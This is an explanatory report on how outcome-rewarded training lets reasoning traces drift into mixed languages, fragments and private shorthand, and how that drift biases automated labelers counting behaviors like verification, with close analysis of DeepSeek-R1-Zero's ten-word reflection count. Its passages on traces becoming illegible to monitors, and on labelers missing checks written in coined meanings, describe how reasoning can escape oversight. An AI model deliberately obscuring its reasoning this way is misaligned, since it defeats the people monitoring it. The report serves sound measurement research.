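# Language mixing and hard-to-read reasoning traces as a problem for automated labelers

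## Reasoning traces, outcome rewards and the programs that label them

A reasoning trace, also called a chain of thought, is the text that a language model writes while working on a task, before its final answer. The model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and each new token depends on the text so far. The model can therefore use the trace as scratch paper, where it writes down an intermediate result, tests it, drops it and tries another approach. In *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology*, Marjanović, Patel and colleagues (2025) studied the traces of DeepSeek-R1, an openly available Chinese model. They found that it typically states the problem, breaks it down to reach a provisional solution, and then re-examines that solution, often several times, before answering.

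Traces can run to thousands of words, and studies collect thousands of them, so researchers usually use a program to mark where a model checks its work or changes course. They then track those marks during training. But training can change the wording of a trace as well as the reasoning in it. Some models start to mix languages, write in fragments or use words in unusual senses. If the program misses checks because of their wording, it will count too few, and the resulting trend may reflect those misses rather than a change in how often the model checks its work.

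### Rewards for the answer alone

Outcome-based reinforcement learning rewards a model for a correct final result and places no direct demand on the wording of its reasoning. In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) trained small models on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers by ordinary arithmetic to reach a target. For example, the player can combine 25, 30, 3 and 4 to reach 32 with (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. A correct answer earned 1 point, a wrong one earned 0, and correct formatting added 0.1. A trace in flawless English and a trace in half-Chinese notes would earn the same reward if both ended in that expression.

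In one common family of training methods, the model attempts the same problem several times, and the algorithm compares each attempt's reward with those of the rest of its group. *LEGO-RL* (Du, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives the usual rule, which is to subtract the group's mean reward from the attempt's reward and divide by the group's standard deviation. Suppose four attempts earn 1, 1, 0 and 0. The mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation 0.5, so the two successes score +1 and the two failures −1. The algorithm then makes the successful attempts more likely and the failed ones less likely. It typically applies one score to every token of an attempt, so a stray foreign word in a successful trace becomes more likely along with the arithmetic. Over many attempts, words that don't affect success should gain probability about as often as they lose it, so the reward neither pushes their frequency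 in a consistent direction nor keeps it from drifting.

*A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) describes the reasoning path under outcome rewards as unconstrained. Prominent published recipes, including the one for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, reward mainly the outcome, according to *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026), though some methods reward individual steps. Many methods also mildly and indirectly restrain the reasoning by penalizing the model for straying from its starting point, but Gandhi and colleagues gave that penalty a weight of only 0.001.

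Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, put the argument in mathematical form. Write x for the problem, z for the trace and y for the correct answer. The expected reward on a problem is the model's probability of reaching the correct answer by any trace at all:

P(y | x) = Σ_z P(z | x) × P(y | x, z)

Because the sum covers every possible trace and only the total counts, the model can move probability from readable traces to unreadable ones without losing reward, as long as the unreadable ones lead to the answer as often. Sullivan and Koller define language drift as a statistical distance (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) between human text and the model's text, and they prove that outcome rewards set no upper limit on it. Supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate written examples, does set a limit, because the examples include the traces.

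The theorem is weaker than it may sound, because the chosen distance grows large whenever a model gives almost no probability to things that people would write. A model that repeated one clear English sentence forever would also count as having drifted very far. The theorem also concerns what the reward permits, and Sullivan and Koller write that this kind of training does not in itself cause drift.

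Sullivan and Koller trained three small models, of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, on grade-school mathematics, using outcome rewards in five runs of each model and imitation in another five. Other small models then tried to guess each final answer from part of the trace, without seeing the question. For the Llama and Gemma models, traces from outcome-based training were harder to follow than traces from imitation. There was virtually no difference for Qwen, the model that could already solve many of the problems before training. Sullivan and Koller infer that drift accompanies the discovery of new ways to solve a task. Three models and one dataset are weak evidence for this, and a small model may fail to guess an answer for reasons other than odd wording. Llama and Gemma models from separate reinforcement learning runs also followed one another's traces less well than their imitation-trained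 counterparts did, so a labeler from the same model family isn't guaranteed an advantage.

### Mixed languages, fragments, shorthand and token soup

Legibility is how well a given reader, human or model, can follow what a trace says. Four things can lower it, and people often lump them together as "unreadable reasoning". The lines below are made-up examples about the Countdown puzzle above.

- Language mixing: "30 − 25 = 5, 再加 3 得到 8, then times 4 is 32, 验算一下, correct."
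- Terse fragments: "30−25 5. +3 8. ×4 32. matches. done."
- Private shorthand: "Park 25 under 30, feed 3, lift by 4. Harbor is clean."
- Token soup: "30 ;; lattice vest −− 8 perhaps}} tramway the の 4 oblige therefore"

Language mixing is the use of more than one natural language within a single trace. In the made-up line, the Chinese words mean "add 3 more to get 8" and "let me check this", so anyone who reads both English and Chinese can follow it. Bilingual people switch languages in the same way, which is why Sullivan and Koller doubt how far language mixing counts as drift. Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, instead score legibility from 0 to 4 for a person with the same language skills as the user. A trace wholly in another language scores 0, the same as gibberish. That score is reasonable for judging whether the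 user can follow the trace, but it is a poor guide to whether a multilingual labeler can.

Terse fragments leave out grammar but keep the ordinary meanings of words, so a patient reader can fill the gaps. Private shorthand is harder to read, even if its sentences are grammatical, because the model uses common words with its own meanings. In a made-up example, "harbor is clean" means "the total matches the target", which is a check. A reader who doesn't know this meaning won't see the check and may not notice that anything is missing.

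Faulty servers, as well as training, can produce token soup (strings of unrelated words and symbols) and stray foreign characters. The blog post *R1 CoT illegibility revisited* reports that DeepSeek-R1's traces became far more legible when only the hosting company changed. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes a server misconfiguration that made its Claude models occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into replies to English prompts.

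Language mixing and hard-to-read traces are more common with some models and tasks than with others. In 2025, Emmons and colleagues tested five models on hard benchmarks and found average legibility of about 97% or higher for each, including DeepSeek-R1, which occasionally switched to Chinese. They scored only traces that led to correct answers, and they used a language model as the scorer. They also distinguished legibility from coverage, which is whether a trace contains the steps that its answer needs. A trace can be illegible to its user and still contain every step, so a labeler may miss steps that are there.

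### Why researchers label behaviors

A behavior label marks a trace, or part of it, as showing a behavior such as backtracking, verification or self-reflection. Researchers use these labels to explain why training works. Gandhi and colleagues gave two models of similar size, Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, the same training on Countdown. Qwen reached about 60% accuracy and Llama about 30%. To find out why, they counted four behaviors in the traces: verification (checking a result), backtracking (giving up a failing approach), subgoal setting (splitting off an intermediate target) and backward chaining (working back from the goal). Qwen's improvement coincided with a rise in verification and backtracking, while Llama showed little of either. When they trained Llama on examples rich in these behaviors before the Countdown training, it caught up with Qwen. The counts led them to try this intervention,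 which is stronger evidence than the counts themselves.

Late in training in the same experiment, Qwen stopped writing remarks such as "8*35 is 280 which is too high" and tried one combination after another until one fitted. Gandhi and colleagues call this later habit implicit checking. Qwen may have stopped checking, or it may only have stopped putting its checks into words, but a labeler that looks for explicit statements would record a decline in checking either way.

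Many current models also search the web, run code or edit files while they reason, so their traces alternate between reasoning, tool calls and results. In *R1-Code-Interpreter* (2025), Chen, Liu and colleagues trained models that could write and run Python mid-trace, and used the language model GPT-4o to judge whether a piece of code tested an earlier answer. The share of traces with such a self-check rose substantially after reinforcement learning.

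Tool calls have a fixed format, which makes some behaviors easier to detect. Du and colleagues trained a coding agent and used a deterministic scan, rather than a language-model judge, to compare 420 records from the start of the run with 420 from the end. The share in which the agent read back a file it had edited rose from 73.6% to 98.1%, and the share in which it ran the test suite rose from 85.0% to 93.6%. Odd prose around a tool call does not affect these counts. However, the scan records only actions, not the reasons for them, and it depends on the model keeping to the format. In a separate run that collapsed, Du and colleagues found a late record in which the model made no tool calls and instead wrote its intended commands in its prose, where nothing executed them. A scan would correctly report that no command ran, but it would miss that the model had tried to run some.

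### Keyword counters and language-model labelers

An automated labeler is a program that marks behaviors in traces, and it usually takes one of two forms. One is a keyword counter, which searches for fixed words and phrases. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) uses terms such as "wait", "hold on", "mistake" and "try again" for backtracking, and "check", "confirm" and "make sure" for self-verification. For programming tasks, its self-verification list also includes terms such as "edge case" and "dry run". A keyword counter needs little compute, and anyone can repeat the count exactly. But it ignores context, so it can count "actually" when the word doesn't signal a change of course, or "check" when the word refers to a bank check in the problem.

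Trace length can also skew a labeler's counts. In the same work, the average length of traces on a coding benchmark grew from 765 before training to about 14,600 at step 20, while accuracy fell. Longer traces have more chances to contain any given word, so a rule that marks any trace containing the word would mark more traces even if the model used it no more often per page.

The alternative is to give a language model a rubric, meaning written instructions on what counts as each behavior. Gandhi and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini answer four questions about every trace, one per behavior, and count the distinct occurrences. *Apriel-Reasoner* (2026) uses a rubric that assigns exactly one label to each step, and the labels include "other". A step counts as backtracking only if it reverses course, and as verification only if there is already a result to check. A language model can recognize a check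 that contains no keyword. But under a one-label rule it must also label steps it cannot follow, and if it labels a real check "other", that check is not counted.

In the made-up examples above, an English keyword counter misses "check" in the mixed-language line because the word is in Chinese, but a multilingual model should find it easily. Both may fail on the shorthand line.

### How labeler error becomes a trend

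Two numbers describe a labeler's errors. Sensitivity is the share of traces that show a behavior which the labeler marks as showing it. Specificity is the share of traces that lack the behavior which the labeler marks as lacking it. The true rate is the share of traces that do show the behavior, and the observed rate is the share that the labeler marks. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, and Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, both use the standard relation between them:

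observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

The first term counts the behavior that the labeler catches, and the second adds its false alarms.

Suppose 400 of 1,000 traces from an early checkpoint (a copy of the model saved during training) contain verification, and the labeler has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95. It correctly marks 360 of the 400 as containing verification and wrongly marks 30 of the other 600, so the observed rate is 39%, compared with a true rate of 40%. At a later checkpoint, the model verifies just as often, but its traces are harder to read and the labeler's sensitivity has fallen to 0.60. The labeler now correctly marks only 240 traces and wrongly marks the same 30, so the observed rate is 27%. A chart of the two checkpoints would show verification falling by almost a third, although the model's behavior has not changed.

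The damage would have been milder if the labeler's error rates had stayed constant. Lee and colleagues show that an imperfect labeler overestimates how often a rare behavior occurs and underestimates how often a common one does. Constant error rates also shrink real changes, multiplying them by sensitivity + specificity − 1. With the early checkpoint's values that factor is 0.85, so a true rise of 20 percentage points appears as 17. The measured change still has the right direction as long as the factor is positive.

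A labeling error that changes during training can create a false trend or reverse a real one. If the true rate had risen to 55% while sensitivity fell to 0.60, the observed rate would still have dropped, from 39% to about 35%. A fall in specificity can instead push the observed rate up. If the labeler started to mistake garbled passages for hesitation, and specificity fell from 0.95 to 0.80 while sensitivity stayed at 0.90, a true rate that stayed at 40% would appear to rise from 39% to 48%.

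Measured values show that these figures are plausible. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), GPT-5.4 classified pairs of comments on scientific papers as similar or not similar, with a sensitivity of 0.871 and a specificity of 0.968. *Catching One in Five* (2026) reports a much lower sensitivity for a judge of agent conversations, which caught only about a fifth of the problem patterns. With a sensitivity that low, one can infer almost nothing about how common the problem is, even from a measured rate near zero.

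Fiedler shows that a judge's error rates can differ widely between the models it judges. On biology questions, one judge's combined score (sensitivity + specificity − 1) was 0.38 for one model's answers and 0.09 for another's. When Fiedler corrected a comparison by assuming the same error rates for both models, one estimate was negative with high confidence although the true difference was positive. Those judgments were about whether answers were correct, not about behaviors, and the models came from different companies. Two checkpoints of one model have more in common, but if the wording has drifted between them, a labeler that is accurate on the first may not be accurate on the second.

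## DeepSeek-R1-Zero: mixed languages and a count of ten English words

DeepSeek-R1-Zero is a reasoning model that the Chinese company DeepSeek trained by outcome-based reinforcement learning alone, without first showing it worked examples. DeepSeek released it in January 2025 together with DeepSeek-R1, a successor with more readable traces. The technical report *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes both models. According to DeepSeek, R1-Zero's traces mixed languages and were hard to read. Later versions of the report also chart how often ten English words appeared in those traces during training. The frequency rose, which DeepSeek took as a sign of growing reflection. R1-Zero is therefore an early example of a model whose wording drifted during training, and such drift could distort a trend based on word counts.

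### Training without a reward for wording

DeepSeek started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a model trained to predict text from web pages and e-books, mostly in Chinese or English. In the supplement to the *Nature* version of the paper, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025), DeepSeek reports that all the reinforcement learning questions were in Chinese or English. The reasoning questions included about 26,000 in mathematics, 17,000 in coding, 22,000 in science and 15,000 in logic. DeepSeek does not say how many were in each language.

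R1-Zero's reward had two parts. For accuracy, a program compared the final answer with a reference answer or ran the model's code against tests. For format, the model had to put its reasoning between a pair of tags. Neither part depended on the language of the reasoning or on whether a person could follow it. In the prompt, DeepSeek told the model only to reason and then answer. It left out instructions to reflect or to use a particular strategy so that it could observe what developed.

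The algorithm also penalized the model for straying from a reference model. Because a model can move far from its starting point over thousands of steps, DeepSeek periodically replaced the reference with the latest version of the model. It did this every 400 steps for a 32-billion-parameter model trained in a similar way. After each replacement, the penalty favored whatever wording the model had recently adopted, including any language mixing.

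R1-Zero's training lasted 10,400 steps. At step 8,200 DeepSeek doubled the maximum response length, and it reports that responses jumped significantly in length at that point. In the first version of the report, R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for high school students, rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. The *Nature* supplement gives 77.9%, so the two versions may not describe the same checkpoint.

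### Readability problems without measurements

DeepSeek names poor readability and language mixing as R1-Zero's main drawbacks, and writes that the model's output is often unsuitable for reading. This complaint covers the answers as well as the reasoning. One of DeepSeek's examples is the lack of Markdown formatting to highlight answers. The summary after the trace also gave only the final answer, without an explanation. None of these problems, including the endless repetition that DeepSeek lists on the models' download page, is private shorthand.

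DeepSeek doesn't report how many R1-Zero traces mix languages, how much of a trace is in the second language, or when in training the mixing began, and it publishes no readability score. The revised report of January 2026 and the *Nature* supplement give much more detail on data and training than the first version. On R1-Zero's readability, they add only DeepSeek's suggestion that the mixing may have come from the base model's training data, which was mostly Chinese and English. Independent counts have since found little mixing in R1-Zero's traces.

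Sampling settings may explain part of that difference. Temperature controls how often a model picks less likely tokens, and DeepSeek recommends values between 0.5 and 0.7 for its R1 models to prevent endless repetition or incoherent output. DeepSeek used a temperature of 1.0 when it collected R1-Zero traces as raw material for DeepSeek-R1, so its staff may have read messier traces than a researcher who follows the recommendation would see.

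DeepSeek filtered and rewrote those traces before using them. It kept those with a correct answer and a readable format, and used automatic rules to remove repetition and mixed languages. Human annotators rewrote some in a conversational style, a language model rewrote more using their examples, and people checked the results. DeepSeek also instructed another of its models, DeepSeek-V3, to translate the reasoning into the language of the question. It then trained the base model to imitate thousands of these examples and ran reinforcement learning again. DeepSeek collected about 600,000 more reasoning samples from the resulting model. Some of this output was chaotic, so it again removed traces with mixed languages, and those with long paragraphs or blocks of code.

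This editing affects what a behavior label means for DeepSeek-R1. DeepSeek preferred first-person examples that included reflection and verification. R1-Zero tends to write "we" or avoid such pronouns, while DeepSeek-R1 more often writes "I". A remark such as "let me check" in a DeepSeek-R1 trace may therefore partly reflect the annotators' style. DeepSeek cautions that the vivid reasoning style mainly reflects the company's design choices. A list of phrases drawn from DeepSeek-R1's traces could miss the same checks in R1-Zero's traces, so a difference between the two models' counts could come from wording alone.

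### A reward for staying in one language

The cleaned-up examples did not end the mixing. When DeepSeek applied reinforcement learning to the model trained on them, it again saw frequent language mixing, particularly when the prompts involved several languages. It responded with a language consistency reward:

language consistency = words in the target language ÷ all words in the trace

DeepSeek added this number to the accuracy reward. If 450 of a trace's 500 words are in the target language, its consistency is 0.9. A correct answer to a mathematics question earns 1, so the total is 1.9, compared with 2.0 for a correct answer whose trace is entirely in the target language.

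A difference of 0.1 in language consistency can matter a great deal, because the algorithm scores each attempt relative to the other attempts at the same question. Suppose all four attempts are correct, and two have a consistency of 1.0 and two of 0.9. The mean total reward is 1.95 and the standard deviation is 0.05, so the consistent traces score +1 and the mixed ones −1, just as two correct and two wrong attempts would if accuracy were the only reward. When a group has both correct and wrong answers, accuracy has much more influence than a small difference in language, so the consistency reward has its strongest effect on questions that the model always gets right or always gets wrong.

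The reward does not penalize the other forms of illegibility, so a trace full of clipped English sentences or private shorthand can still score 1.0. The score also depends on how the program divides text into words, which is less obvious in Chinese because it has no spaces between words.

To test the reward, DeepSeek ran an ablation, an experiment that removes one component to see what it contributes. In the first version of the report, DeepSeek says only that the reward slightly reduced performance. The later versions include charts and identify the model as DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, not R1-Zero. This 7-billion-parameter model had learned to reason by imitating examples, and it also mixed languages during reinforcement learning. Over about 5,000 steps, its language consistency gradually declined without the reward and stayed stable with it. Accuracy on a mathematics benchmark was comparable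 with and without the reward, but accuracy on a coding benchmark was slightly lower with it. DeepSeek accepted the loss because people prefer readable traces.

The decline was modest. The axis of the consistency chart in the *Nature* supplement runs from 0.86 to 1.00, so even without the reward, roughly 86% or more of the words remained in the target language. An average of 0.86 could mean that 14% of the traces are entirely in the wrong language, in which case a labeler that reads only the target language misses every check in them. It could also mean that each trace has 14% of its words in the wrong language. If a trace then contains three checks, and each has an independent 14% chance of being in the wrong language, the labeler misses all three in only about 0.3% of traces (0.14³), so labels for whether a trace contains any check would hardly change. A count of individual checks would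 lose about 14% in both cases, if checks are equally common in both languages.

The ablation is still the clearest evidence in DeepSeek's publications that wording can change steadily during training. A labeler that handles only one language could become less sensitive at each successive checkpoint, which would distort any trend measured across them. The size of the effect in R1-Zero is unknown, because the ablation used a 7-billion-parameter model that was far smaller and had a different starting point.

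The problem could be larger in other languages. *Hidden Language Consistency Phenomena in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) reports tests of the same distilled model on mathematics questions in eight languages at four difficulty levels. The model reasoned consistently in the language of the question for English and Chinese, but not for Arabic, Bengali, French, Swahili or Telugu. DeepSeek had acknowledged a similar limit in DeepSeek-R1, which may reason in English when a question is in neither English nor Chinese.

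Later work also suggests that models can keep to one language without losing much accuracy. *Think Natively* (2025) describes further reinforcement learning on the same 7-billion-parameter model and a smaller one, with rewards for both correctness and consistent language. After two rounds, the models gave correct answers in the right language more often than the original models gave correct answers in any language. But the original models had not had the extra training, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of the language rewards on accuracy.

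### Ten English words as a measure of reflection

In the first version of the report, DeepSeek wrote that reflection arose spontaneously in R1-Zero and supported this with one striking example. Partway through an algebra problem, an intermediate version of the model interrupted itself, called the interruption an "aha moment", and went back over its steps. The revised report and the *Nature* supplement add a count. Three human experts each thought of words that suggest reflection, and then merged their suggestions into a list of ten:

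- "wait", "mistake", "however", "but", "retry"
- "error", "verify", "wrong", "evaluate", "check"

The total number of these words rose 5- to 7-fold from the start of training. DeepSeek also charted "wait" by itself. It was nearly absent early in training, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and spiked after step 8,000. DeepSeek concludes that reflection increased gradually and that the model learned different forms of it at different stages.

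DeepSeek does not discuss the limits of this measure, so the rest of this section is this report's own analysis of DeepSeek's published figures and examples.

One act of reflection can contain several of the listed words or none. In the "aha moment" example, the model writes "wait" three times in a row before it reconsiders its approach, which adds three to the count. It then proposes to "reevaluate" the problem, which adds a fourth only if the program matches "evaluate" inside longer words.

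Two sample traces in the *Nature* supplement show other kinds of error. They come from the training data for DeepSeek-R1, so their style is not exactly R1-Zero's, but the problem is the same. In a coding trace, the model describes a function that will "check if the key is in self.entries". Here "check" refers to what the program should do, not to the model checking its own work, yet it would add one to the count. Later in the trace, the model does check its work by writing "Let me test this logic" and working through an example, but that sentence contains none of the ten words. In the mathematics trace, "but" introduces an ordinary step that rules out one of two cases.

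The charts also suggest that "wait" accounts for little of the overall rise. The axis for all ten words reaches 14,000, while the axis for "wait" reaches 1,400. If both curves come close to the top of their charts, "wait" makes up about a tenth of the total at its peak. DeepSeek does not separately chart the other nine words, which include the common "but" and "however".

### Chinese reflection and the direction of the error

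The list contains only English words, so the count omits remarks such as "检查一下" ("let me check") or "不对" ("that's wrong") and is too low at any checkpoint where the model does some of its reflection in Chinese. This can happen even without language mixing, as when a trace answers a Chinese question entirely in Chinese.

The effect on the trend depends on whether the Chinese share changes. If every reflective word in English is on the list and none in Chinese is, then:

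measured growth = true growth × (later English share ÷ earlier English share)

Suppose reflection grows fivefold. The measured growth would be only 3.75-fold if the English share of reflective words fell from 80% to 60%, and about 6.7-fold if the share rose from 60% to 80%. The same true change could therefore be measured as below DeepSeek's range or near the top of it.

More mixing lowers the English share only for English questions. When a model starts to use English in its answers to Chinese questions, mixing increases the number of words that can match the list. The ablation charts show how much of the text was in the target language, but they do not separate English questions from Chinese ones. For R1-Zero, DeepSeek reports neither the language of the traces over time nor the language of the questions in the count, so it is unknown whether mixing biases the count upward or downward.

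A shift toward English is unlikely to account for the whole rise. The English share would have to grow fivefold, for example from 20% to 100%, to produce fivefold growth with no increase in reflection. Nothing DeepSeek reports suggests a shift that large.

### Longer traces and the doubled limit

Trace length is a more likely source of a large error, because longer traces raise a raw count even when the listed words are no more frequent. Suppose that each point on the chart covers 500 traces. If traces early in training average 1,000 words, with four listed words per 1,000, the count is 2,000. If later traces average 6,000 words at the same rate, the count is 12,000, a sixfold rise that is within DeepSeek's range. Growth in length on this scale is plausible, since DeepSeek describes R1-Zero's reasoning as growing from hundreds to thousands of tokens.

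Repetition would also raise the count. A trace stuck in a loop can repeat "check" or "but" hundreds of times without any further reflection, and a longer trace has more room for such repetition.

A rate of reflective words per thousand words would help show whether the model has become more inclined to check its work at any given point. DeepSeek's curve does not show that this rate increased. The count per trace is still the better measure of how much checking the model does on a problem. In the example above, the model writes six times as many reflective words per problem, and some of the extra length may exist because it keeps going back over its work.

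The late part of the curves, including the rise of "wait", is harder to interpret because the length limit doubled at step 8,200. Responses that would have been cut off at the old limit could then run up to twice as long, and any listed words in the added text were counted, which inflates later counts relative to earlier ones. DeepSeek places the spikes in "wait" after step 8,000, close to the change, so the larger limit may have contributed to what DeepSeek interprets as a new stage of learning.

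The limit alone may not explain the spikes. If the model's behavior had stayed the same, lifting the limit could at most have doubled the average length, since responses that ended before the old limit would not have changed. The count of a word spread evenly through the text could also have at most doubled. The rise from occasional use to spikes on an axis that reaches 1,400 looks larger than that, though DeepSeek gives no exact values. The model may have started to use "wait" more readily, or the word may have been concentrated in the late parts of long traces that the old limit had cut off. Counting "wait" only in the part of each response that falls within the old limit would help separate these explanations.

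## Language switching across checkpoints of English-Chinese models

DeepSeek published no figures for how often R1-Zero mixes languages. Li, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning*, measured this for R1-Zero and nine other models, then tracked a smaller model through training. They also found that some switches come just as the trace starts to express doubt about earlier steps, which is where a labeler looks for checking and backtracking.

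### How the detector finds a switch

Chinese mathematical writing uses Latin letters for variables and functions, so a program that flagged every Latin letter would find mixing in almost any Chinese solution. Li and colleagues wrote a rule-based detector that tries to avoid this:

1. It deletes formulas in LaTeX (the standard markup for mathematics), digits, brackets, operators and Greek letters.
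2. It divides the remaining text into unbroken runs of Chinese characters and of plain Latin letters, and treats the Latin runs as English.
3. It discards Latin runs that are probably notation, such as single letters, function names like "sin", variable names like "ab" and labels of figures like "ABCD".
4. It records a switch wherever a run differs in language from the run before it.

One Chinese sentence in their examples reads "比如当 x = 0 时,因为除法会 undefined" ("for example, when x = 0, because the division is undefined"). The detector drops "x = 0" but keeps "undefined", so it records one switch at that word and another when the Chinese resumes.

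The detector recognizes only English and Chinese, so it would count a French sentence as English and ignore a Russian one. It also finds no switch in a trace that answers a Chinese question entirely in English, although a labeler that reads only Chinese would miss all of it. Li and colleagues partly address this problem by also reporting the share of tokens outside the prompt's language.

False alarms are more likely in Chinese traces than in English ones. A LaTeX command or line of code that the filters miss looks like English, so it counts as a language switch only in a Chinese trace. These errors could explain some of the measured difference between Chinese and English prompts.

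### Rates of mixing by model

Li and colleagues ran the models on MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems at high school to early undergraduate level, in English and in Chinese translation. QwQ-32B-Preview, an early reasoning model from Alibaba's Qwen team, mixed languages the most. Its answers contained a switch on 77.4% of Chinese prompts and 0.6% (3 of 500) of English prompts. The table gives the results for Chinese prompts.

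| Model | Training after text prediction | Answers with a switch | Switches per answer | Tokens outside the prompt's language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | none | 14.8% | 1.98 | 1.42% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | imitation, human feedback | 8.8% | 0.36 | 0.23% |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | includes outcome rewards | 77.4% | 7.22 | 4.28% |
| QwQ-32B | includes outcome rewards | 29.2% | 6.20 | 0.48% |
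| DeepSeek-V3 | imitation, human feedback | 8.4% | 0.39 | 0.08% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | outcome rewards only | 10.9% | 0.21 | 0.82% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | imitation, outcome rewards | 27.1% | 4.39 | 0.38% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | imitation of DeepSeek-R1 | 21.2% | 1.94 | 0.24% |

On English prompts, R1-Zero, R1 and the two distilled models in the comparison (smaller models trained to imitate R1's output) never switched languages. Language mixing should therefore cause few errors in behavior labels when these models work on English problems, at least under the settings that Li and colleagues used.

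Li and colleagues conclude that outcome-based reinforcement learning triggers language mixing, though they call the claim preliminary because the models also differ in other stages of training. The Qwen models fit the claim well, but the DeepSeek models fit it less well because R1-Zero, which had only outcome-based training, mixed languages only slightly more often than DeepSeek-V3. R1-Zero's starting point, DeepSeek-V3-Base, switched in 32.2% of answers, but Li and colleagues discount that figure because the model often rambled. The distilled models switched in more than 20% of answers without any reinforcement learning of their own, so a model can also learn to mix languages by imitation.

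R1-Zero's low rate of mixing contradicts DeepSeek's account, which describes mixing as one of R1-Zero's main faults and R1 as more readable. Li and colleagues suggest that greedy decoding may be the cause. Under greedy decoding, a model always writes the most likely next token, so a foreign word that is only the second choice never appears. But they used greedy decoding for R1 too, so it would explain why R1-Zero mixed less than R1 only if it suppressed much more mixing in R1-Zero, which they did not test. They also accessed the DeepSeek models through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to outside hosts, so a server fault could have affected either result.

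The other columns suggest that the two models mix languages differently. R1 made about 16 switches in each answer that had any, and 0.38% of its tokens were outside the prompt's language. R1-Zero made about two switches, enough to leave Chinese once and return, but 0.82% of its tokens were outside the prompt's language. This works out to roughly five tokens per insertion for R1 and more than a hundred for R1-Zero. A few R1-Zero answers entirely in English would also raise its percentage without adding switches. Either way, R1-Zero has longer passages in the second language, and such a passage can contain a complete check.

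### A checkpoint series on a small model

To see how mixing develops, Li and colleagues had successive checkpoints from the Tina-Open-RS1 training run answer English MATH500 problems, and compared the scores of mixed and single-language responses. Another team had produced the run by applying outcome-based reinforcement learning to a small set of weights added to the 1.5-billion-parameter distilled version of DeepSeek-R1.

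| Training step | Responses with a switch | Mean score, mixed | Mean score, one language |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25.0% | 0.438 | 0.281 |
| 400 | 65.6% | 0.524 | 0.386 |
| 600 | 57.8% | 0.662 | 0.407 |
| 800 | 73.4% | 0.681 | 0.441 |
| 1,200 | 85.9% | 0.555 | 0.611 |
| 1,800 | 100% | 0.688 | none left |
| 2,400 | 100% | 0.688 | none left |

Li and colleagues attribute the rise to the higher scores of mixed responses, which the training algorithm then made more likely.

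The rise is too large to be chance, but the sample is small. Every percentage is a multiple of 1/64, so each checkpoint's figures probably come from 64 responses or a small multiple of that. With 64 responses, the dip between steps 400 and 600 is a difference of five responses, well within sampling error. Mixed responses scored higher only up to step 800, although Li and colleagues write that they consistently did better. At step 1,200 only about nine responses stayed in one language, and they scored higher than the mixed ones. By step 1,800 there were no single-language responses left to compare.

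Differences between problems may also confound the comparison. The published score differences match each response type's mean score minus the mean of all responses at that checkpoint, so they do not compare mixed and single-language answers to the same problem. If the model mixed languages more often on easier problems, mixed responses would score higher even if mixing had no effect.

The 1.5-billion-parameter model also had an unusual starting point. It already mixed languages in a quarter of its responses to English problems, while the 8- and 32-billion-parameter distilled models did so in none, so the larger models may not change in the same way across checkpoints. Part of the gap could come from sampling, because the small model's test compared several responses to the same problem, which requires some randomness, while the other tests used greedy decoding.

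For a labeler, the most serious omission is the amount of Chinese in each response. Li and colleagues report no switch counts or token shares for the checkpoints, and a single Chinese word in an English response is enough to count it as mixed. A rate of 100% could therefore mean whole paragraphs of Chinese or only a few stray words per response, which would barely affect an English keyword count.

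### Training runs that settle on one language

In other experiments, mixing faded as training went on. Wu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Language as a Latent Variable for Reasoning Optimization*, trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on mathematics questions in ten languages. They rewarded correct answers and correct format but not the choice of language, although most training prompts asked for a randomly chosen one. They recorded which language the model used when the prompt left the choice open. Before this training, the model answered Thai questions in Chinese 59% of the time and in Thai 41%. After one pass through the data, it used Chinese 82% of the time and English 17%. After three passes, it used English 99.7% of the time, though some words from the questions' languages still appeared in the English responses.

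Counting English reflection words would have badly mismeasured reflection in this run. Between the first pass and the third, the share of Thai questions answered in English rose 5.8-fold, so the count would have risen by about that much even if the model reflected as often and at the same length. That is as large as the rise DeepSeek reported for R1-Zero, although nothing suggests that R1-Zero's language shifted this much.

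The change can also be abrupt. *When Verifiable Rewards Switch the Language* (2025) describes outcome-based training of Llama-3.2-3B on grade-school mathematics in Ukrainian. Between about steps 100 and 250, the model's reasoning switched from Ukrainian to English and its accuracy rose sharply. By the end, 0.3% of the words were Ukrainian and 96.8% were English. A count of English words would have jumped along with accuracy, and a researcher could easily have concluded that new reflection caused the improvement.

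Chinese was more stable in Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen-2.5-1.5B, which still wrote more than 92% of their words in Chinese on the grade-school test after the same kind of training on Chinese problems. OLMo2-1B, which was trained mostly on English text, fell from about 76% to 0.3%. Adding harder problems to a grade-school training set made the drift worse, lowering the share of words Qwen-2.5-1.5B wrote in Korean from 94% to 14.5%. In the Ukrainian run, lowering the sampling temperature during training from 1.0 to 0.8 kept 81% of the words in Ukrainian but reduced accuracy by about 5 points.

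Reinforcement learning does not easily increase the use of a language that the model almost never produces. *Cost of Reasoning in non-English Languages* (2026) reports that after 4,000 steps with a reward for Japanese, only 6 of 192 traces from Qwen-3-8B contained any Japanese characters. In the Tina run, a quarter of responses were already mixed at the start, which may have been necessary for the later rise.

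### Input language, difficulty and quoted phrases

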